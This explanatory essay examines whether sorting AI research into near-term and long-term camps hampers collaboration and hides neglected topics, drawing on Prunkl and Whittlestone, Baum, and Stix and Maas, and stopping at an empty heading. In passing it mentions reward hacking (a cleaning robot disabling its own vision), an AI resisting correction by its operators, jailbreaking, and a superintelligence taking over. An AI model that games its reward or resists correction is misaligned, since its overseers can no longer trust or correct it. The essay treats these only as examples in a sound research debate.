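# Does dividing AI research into near-term and long-term hamper collaboration and hide neglected topics?

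## The near-term/long-term distinction and the claim made against it

Since about 2016, people who study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society have often divided their subject in two by how soon the issues arise. "Near-term" work deals with problems that AI already causes or will soon cause, such as loss of privacy and biased decisions. "Long-term" work deals with systems far more capable than present ones, and especially with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The near-term/long-term framing is the habit of sorting AI issues, or the people who study them, into these two groups.

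Several authors think that dividing AI research into near-term and long-term does harm. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) made the two main criticisms, which are that the division hampers collaboration and leads researchers to overlook topics that belong to neither group.

### A research question from each side

Some police forces use software that predicts where crimes will happen based on past records. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, asked whether such predictions drive overpolicing of marginalized communities. They wanted researchers to study the social and political history of the records, consult residents and compare their reports with the police data, and check whether police use similar techniques to detect misconduct by their own officers. They cited a study of Chicago, where an algorithm identified people likely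 to be involved in a shooting. It made those people more likely to draw police attention and did not reduce crime. Such questions belong to AI ethics, the study of harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. People often label AI ethics near-term.

AI safety is research on making capable AI systems behave as intended and on preventing severe accidents or misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that receives a numerical reward whenever it sees no mess. The robot can earn the full reward by disabling its own vision or by covering the mess with something opaque. Researchers call this failure reward hacking, and designers need to write rewards that a system cannot satisfy by cheating. Reward hacking is a nuisance in an office, but in *Transcript: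 Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), Amodei says that the same kinds of failure, in a system more powerful than humans, lead to the catastrophes that long-term thinkers describe. This is why the problem is called long-term, although researchers can study it without an advanced AI.

### How the split arose

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be difficult to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals. The book persuaded some prominent people in technology and irritated many AI researchers. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

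The quarrel became public in 2016. The White House held four workshops on AI between May and July, and Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, watched all of them. Many speakers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. But Conn noticed that when they discussed their own research, they raised control, transparency and bias, which would also matter for advanced systems. That June, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that alarm about an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Crawford and Calo repeated the complaint in *Nature* in October.

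*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also appeared in June 2016, and Amodei meant it for what he called a "middle space" between existing engineering work and speculation about the far future. It set aside scenarios of superintelligence as unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents, and expressed strong support for work on privacy and fairness. In the conversation that Conn published, Amodei told the interviewer, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that even Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries, had praised the paper. An agenda that did much to define technical AI safety was therefore, by design, mostly about present and near-future machines. That October, Baum (2016) was already arguing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two sides had more common ground than they thought.

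Two conferences began in February 2018, three weeks apart. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) met in New Orleans and drew on both groups. Its call for papers (*AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*) invited work on "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" as well as on fairness. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute among the sponsors, alongside IBM and DeepMind's ethics group. The same person chaired a session on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human values, and the session on bias and fairness that directly followed it.

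The other conference, which met in New York, focused more narrowly on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithmic systems. Its organisers called it FAT* and renamed it FAccT after the 2020 meeting. According to ACM FAccT, it grew out of a workshop series that had run for more than four years. One of its first two prize-winning papers examined software that a Pennsylvania county used to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. AI safety gained no equivalent conference. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences, and much of their newest work appears only as preprints and blog posts.

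By this time writers had begun to name the groups. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, wrote of "two seemingly separate communities of researchers". They wrote "seemingly" because they thought it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

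### From near-term and long-term to ethics and safety

People now usually call the same dispute AI ethics versus AI safety. It reached a much larger public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that over 30,000 people signed the letter, and that researchers working on existing harms objected to the attention it gave to speculative ones.

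Bristow and colleagues find fault with all four labels. Bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" is a poor name for them. Loss of control over AI systems may cause significant harm within a decade, which makes "long-term" doubtful. Concern for future generations is itself an ethical position. Being wrongly singled out by the police because of biased software is a safety problem in any ordinary sense of the word.

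The change of labels matters for the evidence, because nearly every measurement of the divide compares AI ethics with AI safety. None of the large counts sorts papers by how far off their subject lies. The two distinctions overlap, but each field contains work of both kinds:

| | Present or near-future systems | Much more advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Gender bias in hiring software | Whether intelligent machines could have moral status |
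| AI safety | "Jailbreaking": tricking a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions | Keeping control of a superhuman system |

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers. Their safety keywords include "existential risk", but also "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "guardrails", which concern chatbots already on the market. If a specialist in jailbreaking has never co-authored a paper with a specialist in hiring bias, that adds to the gap they measure between the fields, even though both people do near-term work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) also connects safety research to current systems, pairing three of the 2016 safety problems with real cases of systems in use.

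Sorting papers by conference introduces a different error, since it can count safety papers as ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted all 1,775 papers published at AIES and FAccT since 2018 as ethics. But the first AIES programme included Ryan Carey's paper on "incorrigibility", an AI system's resistance to correction by its operators, which is a classic safety topic. Such papers may make the ethics side look more interested in safety than it is. The split between ethics and safety is therefore an imperfect proxy for the one between near-term and long-term research, and a gap between ethics and safety may be due as much to method or discipline as to time horizon.

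### The four steps of the claim

The claim against the framing runs as follows:

1. People sort the field by time.
2. The sorting makes them see two opposed camps, and the camps misread each other.
3. Members of the two camps then collaborate less than their shared interests would warrant.
4. Topics that fit neither camp go unstudied.

Each step needs its own evidence, because each could be true while the next is false. The division itself could also cause topics to be overlooked, even if the two camps worked well together on everything else.

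The best evidence that people sort AI research by time would be researchers, funders and conference organisers using "near-term" and "long-term" to draw up agendas or decide whose work to read. The claim fails if they mostly sort by discipline, method or moral priority and add the time labels afterwards. The record from 2016 is mixed. The speakers Conn heard rejected long-term topics because they were long-term. Crawford and Calo distinguished deployed systems from hypothetical ones, and complained that companies test products on the public without sustained research on "medium- or even near-term effects". Their objection was as much about how real a harm is as about when it occurs.

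Hostility between the two sides is weak evidence that they misunderstand each other, because people can disagree fiercely and still understand each other well. Cases where one side attacks a position the other does not hold would be stronger evidence. A survey would be better still if it asked researchers to describe the other side's views and compared their answers with what that side reports. To blame the near-term/long-term framing, one would need to find more mistakes among researchers who think in terms of two camps than among those who don't. If each side described the other correctly and still objected, misunderstanding would not explain the dispute.

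Bristow and colleagues give a reason to expect misreading. Political scientists treat the sorting of opinions into exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict, partly because it leaves fewer people with mixed views who can explain each group to the other. But that work concerns political conflict and may not apply to researchers. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* also mentions an "artificial divide" whose two sides take a reductionist view of each other's work, but it is summarizing Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper and adds no evidence of its own.

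Most of the numbers concern the claim that there is too little collaboration, and they are easy to misread. They usually come from a co-authorship network, which links two researchers if they have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. It can be high even if everyone picks co-authors at random. In that case, if one group makes up a share $p$ of the network, the expected homophily is roughly $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 50% for two groups of equal size and 82% for a nine-to-one split.

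For this reason researchers compare the real network with a null model, a randomised version that shows what the measure would give by chance. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship among computer scientists, kept the network fixed and shuffled the race and gender labels of its members. It found clear homophily by race in the three largest groups, but no clear sign of the preference of men for male co-authors that some earlier studies had reported. It suggested that a lack of such controls might explain the earlier result. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled labels, and in a further test they rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same.

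A result well above chance would show only that the groups are separate, whereas the claim is that they are more separate than their interests justify. Testing this would require comparing people who work on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report, for instance, that both fields study how to make the workings of AI systems intelligible. One could check whether an ethics researcher and a safety researcher who share that subject write together less often than two researchers from the same field who share it. If the difference disappeared once topic and method were equal, there would be no missing collaboration to explain. The framing also cannot have created the FAccT community, because the workshops behind FAccT began before the public quarrel of 2016, although it may have helped to keep that community apart.

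A neglected research area is a topic that gets less study than its importance warrants, so any example rests partly on a judgement of importance. To make a convincing case, a critic of the near-term/long-term division would have to name the topic in advance, search for work on it under other names and in other disciplines such as law and sociology, and find little. The critic would then have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as lack of money, lack of data or difficulty. Growth in a topic after people dropped the two categories would be good evidence that the division had hidden it, but finding a large existing literature that critics had missed would count against the claim. Crawford and Calo's "blind spot" shows how hard it is to identify the cause of neglect. In 2016 they found no agreed methods for assessing the sustained effects of deployed AI on human populations, which looks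 like a subject that might fall between near-term and long-term work. However, they blamed the attention given to distant risks and did not mention the division of the field.

Those who accept the claim want clearer terms, or want the two groups to cooperate on practical work without first agreeing on basic principles. Some opponents reply that the groups are in a real conflict over values, power and resources, which clearer terms will not end. Others think separate communities are useful because each can pursue its own questions without compromising.

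## The case that the framing hides shared interests and missing topics

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone presented their paper at AIES in February 2020. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which most people associated with long-term issues. Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which tried to cover both near-term and long-term issues.

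They accept dividing up the field, since researchers need some way to describe their agendas, find partners and notice gaps. A division by underlying priorities might even serve researchers better than a division by subject, because the effects of AI cut across disciplines and industries. But they object that "near-term" and "long-term" each stand for several priorities at once.

### Four questions in two words

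They collected definitions from five publications and found that a single author may define the two terms by different standards. In 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Miles Brundage defined short-term policy as dealing with issues that society is "grappling with today", such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes. He defined long-term issues as those that arise only once AI is much more advanced, or that become much more serious then. The first definition depends on the date and the second on how capable AI is, so some issues fit both. Societies already argue about surveillance, for example, and more advanced AI could make it far worse. Other issues fit neither, such as a harm that today's software is causing but that nobody will notice for twenty years.

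The other definitions involve more than timing. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe longer-term concerns as "less certain", which adds the question of how much we know. Edward Parson and colleagues wrote of "the existential risks of extreme AI advances", which adds the question of how bad the outcomes could be.

Prunkl and Whittlestone list "problem X that we are facing today with AI" as a definition of near-term. The phrase comes from *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, in which Krakovna (2018) described a common complaint that superintelligence distracts from the real problem X, where X might be bias, unemployment or privacy. Krakovna was reporting other people's words in order to disagree with them, not really defining the term. Five publications are also a small sample, enough to show that the terms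 are ambiguous but not how often the ambiguity confuses anyone.

Prunkl and Whittlestone then separate four dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical "near-term" priority | Typical "long-term" priority |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | Effects that we understand fairly well | Uncertain, speculative effects |
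| Extremity | Effects of any size | Particularly large effects |

All four are matters of degree, and the table shows only the two ends of each. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, while certainty and extremity have more to do with people's motives. Some researchers want to work on problems they can already observe, and others on whatever could do the most damage. It is difficult to do both because most of the worst outcomes have never happened. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a central cause of the split. If they are right, the disagreement between near-term and long-term researchers is largely about evidence and stakes.

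People can also end up in the same group for different reasons. One researcher may study present systems because they feel a duty to people alive today, another because they find advanced AI too hard to predict, and a third because they think today's problems are as serious as any future ones. Someone who thinks society should help the worst off first will probably study AI's effects on social justice, whatever they think of speculative risks. Others disagree about facts, such as how fast AI will progress or whether work done now could influence distant events.

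### Police use of facial recognition

Suppose a police force buys software that compares faces on street cameras with photographs of wanted people. Most people would call this a near-term issue, but it raises questions all along the four dimensions.

- **Capabilities.** A researcher could study the software as it is, or a much better system that follows everyone in a city at once.
- **Impacts.** This week, officers might stop an innocent person because of a false match. Decades from now, people might no longer expect to be anonymous in public.
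- **Certainty.** Researchers can measure false matches by testing the software on faces they already know. It is much harder to find out whether the cameras will make people afraid to protest.
- **Extremity.** One mistaken arrest is a small event by comparison with a government that can find all its opponents and so stay in power forever. Such lasting control could be an existential risk.

A study of false matches by police camera software is near-term in every respect. A study of whether today's police camera software could help a government stay in power forever is near-term only in the capabilities it considers, since the impacts are distant, uncertain and extreme. Anyone who sorts research by subject will probably file both under near-term, so a researcher who worries about existential risk may never read the second one.

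Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, expect surveillance, job automation and military AI to become more disruptive as AI improves. On that view, people who study police cameras now and people who worry about far more powerful surveillance later are concerned with the same problem at different stages.

The example also shows a weakness in the four dimensions. "Impacts" still covers both when an effect begins and how long it lasts. Loss of anonymity, for instance, could begin now and last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention both questions when they first list what people mix up, but do not separate them in the four dimensions.

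### The map of capabilities and impacts

To show how the two time-related dimensions differ, they draw a plot with capabilities along the bottom, from current to much more advanced, and impacts up the side, from immediate to distant. The AI Now Institute, a New York University research group that included Kate Crawford, is in the bottom left corner because it studied the immediate effects of current systems. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI spans the top because it studied the distant effects of both current and advanced systems. Whittlestone's centre in Cambridge covers much more of the plot.

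Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own work in the upper left. They study the medium- to long-term effects of present and somewhat better systems, mainly because they think others have neglected these effects. This is also a natural area for the two sides to work together, since AI Now's researchers knew how current systems worked in practice and the Oxford centre's researchers were used to thinking about distant effects.

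However, the map also provides evidence against the claim of neglect. The Oxford centre, a prominent long-term group, already did some work in the upper left. Prunkl and Whittlestone also note that people had by then widened "long-term" to include issues with long-lasting consequences, such as AI's effects on the balance of power between countries. The labels had therefore not stopped long-term researchers from studying systems close to present ones. There may still have been too little of this work, but the map includes too few groups to tell.

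### How many combinations the two labels leave out

If each of the four dimensions had only two values, there would be $2^4 = 16$ combinations. "Near-term" refers to one of them (current, immediate, certain, any size) and "long-term" to another (advanced, distant, uncertain, extreme), which leaves fourteen without a name.

One objection is that the dimensions are correlated, so many of the fourteen may be rare or impossible. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the dimensions are not entirely independent. Studying very large effects may require accepting more speculative questions, and the timing of technical advances is related to the timing of their effects.

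To see how much this matters, one can assume some very strong correlations. Suppose that advanced systems never have immediate impacts, because they do not exist yet, and that neither extreme impacts nor distant impacts are ever certain. These three rules eliminate nine of the sixteen combinations. Seven are left, and five of those have no name:

| Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Example of a question |
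|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Immediate | Uncertain | Any size | Do chatbots make students worse at writing? |
| Current | Immediate | Uncertain | Extreme | Could AI in a power grid cause a deadly accident? |
| Current | Distant | Uncertain | Any size | Will constant data collection change what people consider private? |
| Current | Distant | Uncertain | Extreme | Could facial recognition keep a government in power forever? |
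| Advanced | Distant | Uncertain | Any size | How would far better AI tutors change schools? |

Four of the five concern current systems, which fits the view that the distant or extreme effects of present AI are easy to miss. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* warns of accidents in critical infrastructure that could kill many people, a risk much like the power-grid example.

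The rules are probably too strict: advanced systems, for example, could have immediate impacts if they arrived within a year or two. So the objection rules out some unnamed combinations but not all of them. But a combination can lack a name without being neglected. Many people started studying how chatbots affect students' writing without needing a special label for the topic.

### Etzioni's dispute with Bostrom

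Prunkl and Whittlestone's main example of how the two sides misread each other is a 2016 dispute about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a professional association of AI researchers send one question to 193 of its fellows. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of them expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with a subtitle saying that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

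The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Bostrom had never said superintelligence was close. He had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was about to happen. He argued in the book that a superintelligent machine could do enormous harm whenever it arrived, and that people should start preparing well in advance.

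Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so as no threat. But Russell gave "more than 25 years" as his answer in Etzioni's survey while also warning publicly about the danger. The survey did not ask about danger. Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers did, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

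Of the four dimensions, Bostrom's claim was about extremity, but Etzioni answered it with data about capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in 2016. A survey of arrival dates cannot settle that disagreement.

Etzioni and his critics also had more in common than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told GeekWire that the popular picture of an "evil AI" was far from reality, and Dafoe and Russell did not believe in one either. They described the danger of a machine that is more intelligent than the people who set its objectives and that behaves in ways those people cannot predict or reverse. Such a machine does not need to be malicious or conscious. In a response printed below their article, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher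 who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

This is a clear case of one researcher attacking a position that another did not hold, but it is weaker evidence that the near-term/long-term framing was to blame. Etzioni may have misread the book, or he may have thought that nobody can usefully plan more than 25 years ahead, which would be an opinion and not a misunderstanding. Prunkl and Whittlestone also give no case of a long-term researcher misreading a near-term one. Etzioni's praise for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that same year does support them, because it suggests he was open to some of the same concerns when someone described them without referring to superintelligence.

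Clearer language would not end every dispute of this kind. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the lower the probability at which we should take it seriously. He compared the editors to the managers who overruled their engineers and let the space shuttle *Challenger* launch in 1986.

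The dispute with *Nature* is about how to weigh extremity against certainty. Restating both views using the four dimensions would clarify the disagreement but not resolve it. Price's principle also has a well-known difficulty. If a tiny chance of a large enough disaster always counts, the principle could rule out almost anything. Price replies that experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny, so his defence depends on those estimates as well as the principle.

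### Topics between the two groups

Prunkl and Whittlestone also worry that the division leaves some topics unstudied. People use "long-term" for both advanced systems and distant effects, so they may assume that the two go together and overlook the distant effects of systems that already exist. Examples include whether algorithms now in use could make some injustices irreversible, and how software that depends on personal data is changing what people expect to keep private. On privacy, the paper cites a 2015 article in an information systems journal that had already called for action on the long-term effects of "datification", so at least one other discipline had noticed the topic before the public quarrel began.

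Dividing research into only two groups can also hide the middle of each scale. Few people may ask what medicine or schooling will look like in five to ten years if current trends continue, or what problems will come from AI that is much better than today's but far short of superintelligence. The University of Cambridge essay recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when effects are close enough to predict but not yet too established to change. Baum has since addressed the medium term in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020).

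Whether these topics deserve more study depends on how long "long-term" is. If it means decades, biased lending software could matter, because families who cannot borrow may pass on less to their children. Prunkl and Whittlestone do not explain how such software could still make a difference much further ahead, so someone concerned with the next thousand years might reasonably choose to leave the topic to others.

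The evidence of neglect is also thin. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite only Parson and colleagues for the claim that researchers have overlooked the middle ground. Parson's group was introducing its own project on AI's medium-term effects, which it had chosen partly because it thought the subject received less attention. The group may well have been right, but people starting a project usually think others have overlooked its subject.

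### How present and future problems connect

A year before Prunkl and Whittlestone, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued more directly for shared interests. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* says each side has good reasons to take the other's work seriously. It argues that people who worry about advanced AI should care about what happens now, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. In a passage that Price quotes, it says that technology can show "strong path dependence", which means that decisions made now can restrict later choices. For example, if a law let the police keep images of everyone's face, the images would still be there when much better software arrived. In return, people who work on privacy or bias could use long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning.

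Stix and Maas add that present problems affect how vulnerable society will be to later ones. AI could make society more turbulent, or people could settle on unhelpful ways of thinking about the technology, and either would make it harder to deal with more powerful systems.

Near-term and long-term research also share technical problems. Krakovna names interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system. Both matter for today's systems and for much more capable ones.

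Krakovna also found little competition between the two kinds of work for money or talent. Donors who supported research on advanced AI were unlikely to fund work that had no bearing on it, so their money was not being taken from present problems. Few researchers had moved into that field, which was still very small. The two could compete for media attention, because articles could focus on one set of issues at the expense of the other. Krakovna would have been happy for all of that attention to go to present systems, since most articles about superintelligence were alarmist and had made AI researchers dismiss the subject. These were impressions from 2018, without figures, and they describe a much smaller field than today's.

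Krakovna concedes that people who care most about social justice tend to work on bias, while those who care most about the distant future tend to work on superintelligence. This complicates the case for shared interests, because two researchers can share a technical problem and still have little reason to write a paper together. One may study interpretability to help people challenge a bank that refuses them a loan, and the other to help engineers tell whether a future system is deceiving them. They might use the same mathematics but need different data, partners and tests of success.

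### What the authors recommend, and what supports it

Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to do three things:

1. Say exactly what "near-term" or "long-term" refers to. In particular, separate immediate and distant impacts from current and advanced capabilities, and treat both as matters of degree.
2. State the assumptions behind their priorities. The paper praises Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for saying openly that it focuses on extreme risks, but adds that Dafoe could have explained the reasons more fully.
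3. Try to understand why other people have different priorities. Conferences, workshops and journals could help by giving researchers a place to debate these basic questions.

They hope that this will lead to more collaboration, more coherent research agendas and the discovery of neglected topics. None of the three steps would take much effort, and the first would be worthwhile even if the labels had done no harm, because it would make papers easier to understand.

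These arguments are supported by conceptual analysis and a few illustrations. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not count joint papers, interview researchers or search systematically for work on the topics they call neglected. They word their claims suitably carefully, writing that a binary distinction "may have led" researchers to neglect some impacts. Stix and Maas similarly call their list of reasons for the split an "indicative sketch", and say that interviews or opinion surveys would improve it. Many of the people who make this case worked at a few institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. They were well placed to see both sides of the split, but other researchers may have found the labels less of an obstacle, or hardly thought about them.

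Conceptual analysis convincingly shows that "near-term" and "long-term" are ambiguous, but it cannot show that the ambiguity keeps researchers from working together. Historians disagree about when the "early modern" period ended and still write books together. AI research could be different if, as Stix and Maas suggest, a perceived division can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Researchers who believe there are two camps may choose their colleagues and conferences accordingly.

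## Proposals to cooperate despite the disagreement, and their results

Other writers accept that the two sides care about different things and look for work the sides could do together. Each side could support a project for its own reasons, so researchers would not have to agree on which problems matter most.

### Presentists, futurists and a new dividing line

Baum made an early proposal of this kind in 2018. He calls the near-term side presentists and the long-term side futurists, and he thinks they approach the subject from opposite directions. Many futurists begin with the ethical principle that all lives have equal value. Future lives then count as much as present ones, and there could be far more of them. These futurists look for anything that could change the distant future, so when they set priorities they weigh advanced AI against nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all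 against biased software. Presentists begin with the AI that people are building now and ask how it affects society.

Baum finds it ironic that the belief that everyone matters equally leads some people to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing, and others to set that problem aside because it may make little difference in the long run. He does not try to settle who is right.

Each faction also includes people with little interest in AI's effects on society. Some futurists want to build a machine with human-level intelligence because that is a long-standing goal of their field. Many presentists want to write better programs and think the social effects are someone else's responsibility. Baum therefore proposes a new dividing line, between "intellectualists", who would develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who would develop it for its effects on society. A specialist in hiring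 bias and a specialist in superintelligence would then be on the same side. He illustrates this by rewriting the passage in which Kate Crawford called alarm about existential threats a distraction. In his version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as a scientific triumph, and the serious problems include both discrimination and a possible threat to humanity.

Baum suggests three things that societalists of both kinds could support:

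1. They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. Norms can last a long time, so researchers who learn to care about the effects of today's systems would probably still care when more advanced ones arrive.
2. They could do technical research that makes any AI system safer. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
3. They could work on policy. Rules for present systems give lawyers and officials practice, and a government that hires AI experts for today's problems will have them when harder ones come.

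He advises starting with near-term issues in most cases, because AI researchers and politicians already care about them. Some people recruited this way might later take an interest in future generations. The advice makes sense for futurists, but someone who has spent a career on discrimination could reasonably dislike seeing the subject used to recruit people for a different cause.

The proposal also doesn't settle the hardest disagreement, which is over which effects of AI should get money and attention first. Societalists would still have to decide that, and Baum calls it normal ethical and political debate. One of his policy ideas has the same weakness. He cites a suggestion that lawmakers write rules in general terms so that they still apply when technology changes, for example by telling developers to choose the design that is more beneficial to society. Presentists and futurists could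 both support such a rule and still disagree about which design it requires in any given case.

### Agreements that leave out the reasons

Stix and Maas wanted something more specific, and borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, where the American scholar Cass Sunstein had named it. In such an agreement, people agree on a practical step but disagree about the reasons for it. Judges, for instance, may all decide that a prisoner should go free while holding different theories of what the constitution means. On a larger scale, countries with very different religions and philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

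Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least for now, and people urgently need to act on a shared problem. They thought AI policy met both conditions. The field was young enough to change, but public opinion and political interests would soon harden. If researchers quarrelled in public, politicians might start treating them as rival interest groups rather than experts, and people who saw AI as an arms race between countries might shape policy instead.

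The plan assumes that experts have more influence when they act together, and Stix and Maas support this with three historical cases. The cautionary case is nanotechnology, where Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued publicly in 2003 about whether tiny machines could build things molecule by molecule. Popular coverage reduced the argument to a contest between two camps, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to win political support for developing the technology responsibly.

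The other two cases are successes. In 1975, scientists and lawyers at Asilomar, California, set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists worked together to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. They agreed on concrete goals, built ties with Soviet scientists and persuaded important American officials, which helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

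These cases only weakly support the proposal. Three examples cannot show how often united experts get their way, and neither success was clearly an incompletely theorized agreement. The scientists at Asilomar shared a fear of new infectious diseases. The missile scientists spread a common theory of how nuclear deterrence worked. Both groups agreed on much of the reasoning as well as the policy, so it is hard to know whether people who agreed only on the policy would have done as well.

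Stix and Maas name four areas of AI policy where they expect agreement to be possible:

- **Publishing research.** Some people worry that criminals will misuse new AI models or that the models will spread false information. Others worry about what happens if developers one day publish far more advanced systems openly. Both could support more care before publication.
- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers had already worked on this for years with groups from both sides, including the Future of Life Institute.
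- **Public debate.** A society that cannot tell true reports from AI-generated false ones will handle any problem badly, whether the problem is near or distant.
- **Manipulation.** Companies and governments can use AI to steer what people see and do. This harms people's independence now, and it could also help one party or generation fix its values in place indefinitely.

They also suggest joint research on what makes AI companies behave better. Researchers could check, for example, whether companies fix a biased or unsafe product after someone names it publicly, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do. This may be the paper's most practical idea, because the answers would be equally useful for reducing bias and preventing a catastrophe.

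### When the reasons start to matter

Stix and Maas acknowledge that, under their plan, people who set their reasons aside may not know where their agreement ends, and a new question can break it suddenly. An early agreement can also cut short an argument that might have led both sides to prefer another policy. For these reasons they see incompletely theorized agreements as a stopgap. They do not want the two communities to merge, and think variety is generally good for a science.

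They most fear an agreement on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". People who sign such a statement have put aside their debate without gaining any policy. An agreement on a certification scheme that requires particular safety tests would be much better.

The two sides might agree on how to publish research because they have not yet asked what the agreement is for, and it could then fail. Suppose they persuade a laboratory to test a new language model for misuse before releasing it, and the model passes. People who study discrimination may want the laboratory to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that outsiders can examine it. People who worry about more powerful systems may object that nobody can take weights back after release, and that each release makes the next one harder to refuse.

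Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers connecting ethics and safety often discuss how open AI should be. Many focus on misuse and staged release, much as Stix and Maas expected, while others focus on who controls AI and who can afford it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued with colleagues that open weights protect users if a company changes its strategy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the central disagreement is about how much centralized control of AI is justified. A shared rule about checking models before release would not settle that disagreement.

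### Four ways for the two fields to relate

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways researchers in AI ethics and AI safety can deal with each other. They ask how directly researchers discuss the other field's positions and how far they combine the two fields' ideas.

| Mode | What researchers do | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | Exposes whose evidence counts and who has money and status | Personal attacks and caricatures |
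| Disengagement | Avoid the substance of the dispute | Leaves time for concrete work and protects funding | Nobody corrects the caricatures |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share conferences and committees but avoid hard questions | Builds broad coalitions | Topics between the fields get lost, and each field reinvents the other's methods |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements openly and work together where possible | Produces shared definitions, tests and policies | May be impractical, or may weaken demands that one side was right to make |

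Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement a little unfairly. They describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but they count any paper as disengaged if it never mentions the other field and keeps to its own concerns. About 95% of the papers they sorted fall into this group. Someone who measures gender bias in hiring software may have no reason to discuss superintelligence, so leaving it out is not a refusal.

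The incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas propose has nearly the same purpose as coexistence in the table. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that coexistence can let the two sides present a united front to regulators without resolving deep differences. Under critical bridging, the two sides would also write down their disagreements before or while they work together, for instance through structured debates or by attacking the same AI system from both points of view to find its faults. That should make it easier to see in advance where an agreement will end, but it also gives people more chances to quarrel before they have agreed on anything.

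### Why they defend only the bridging of problems

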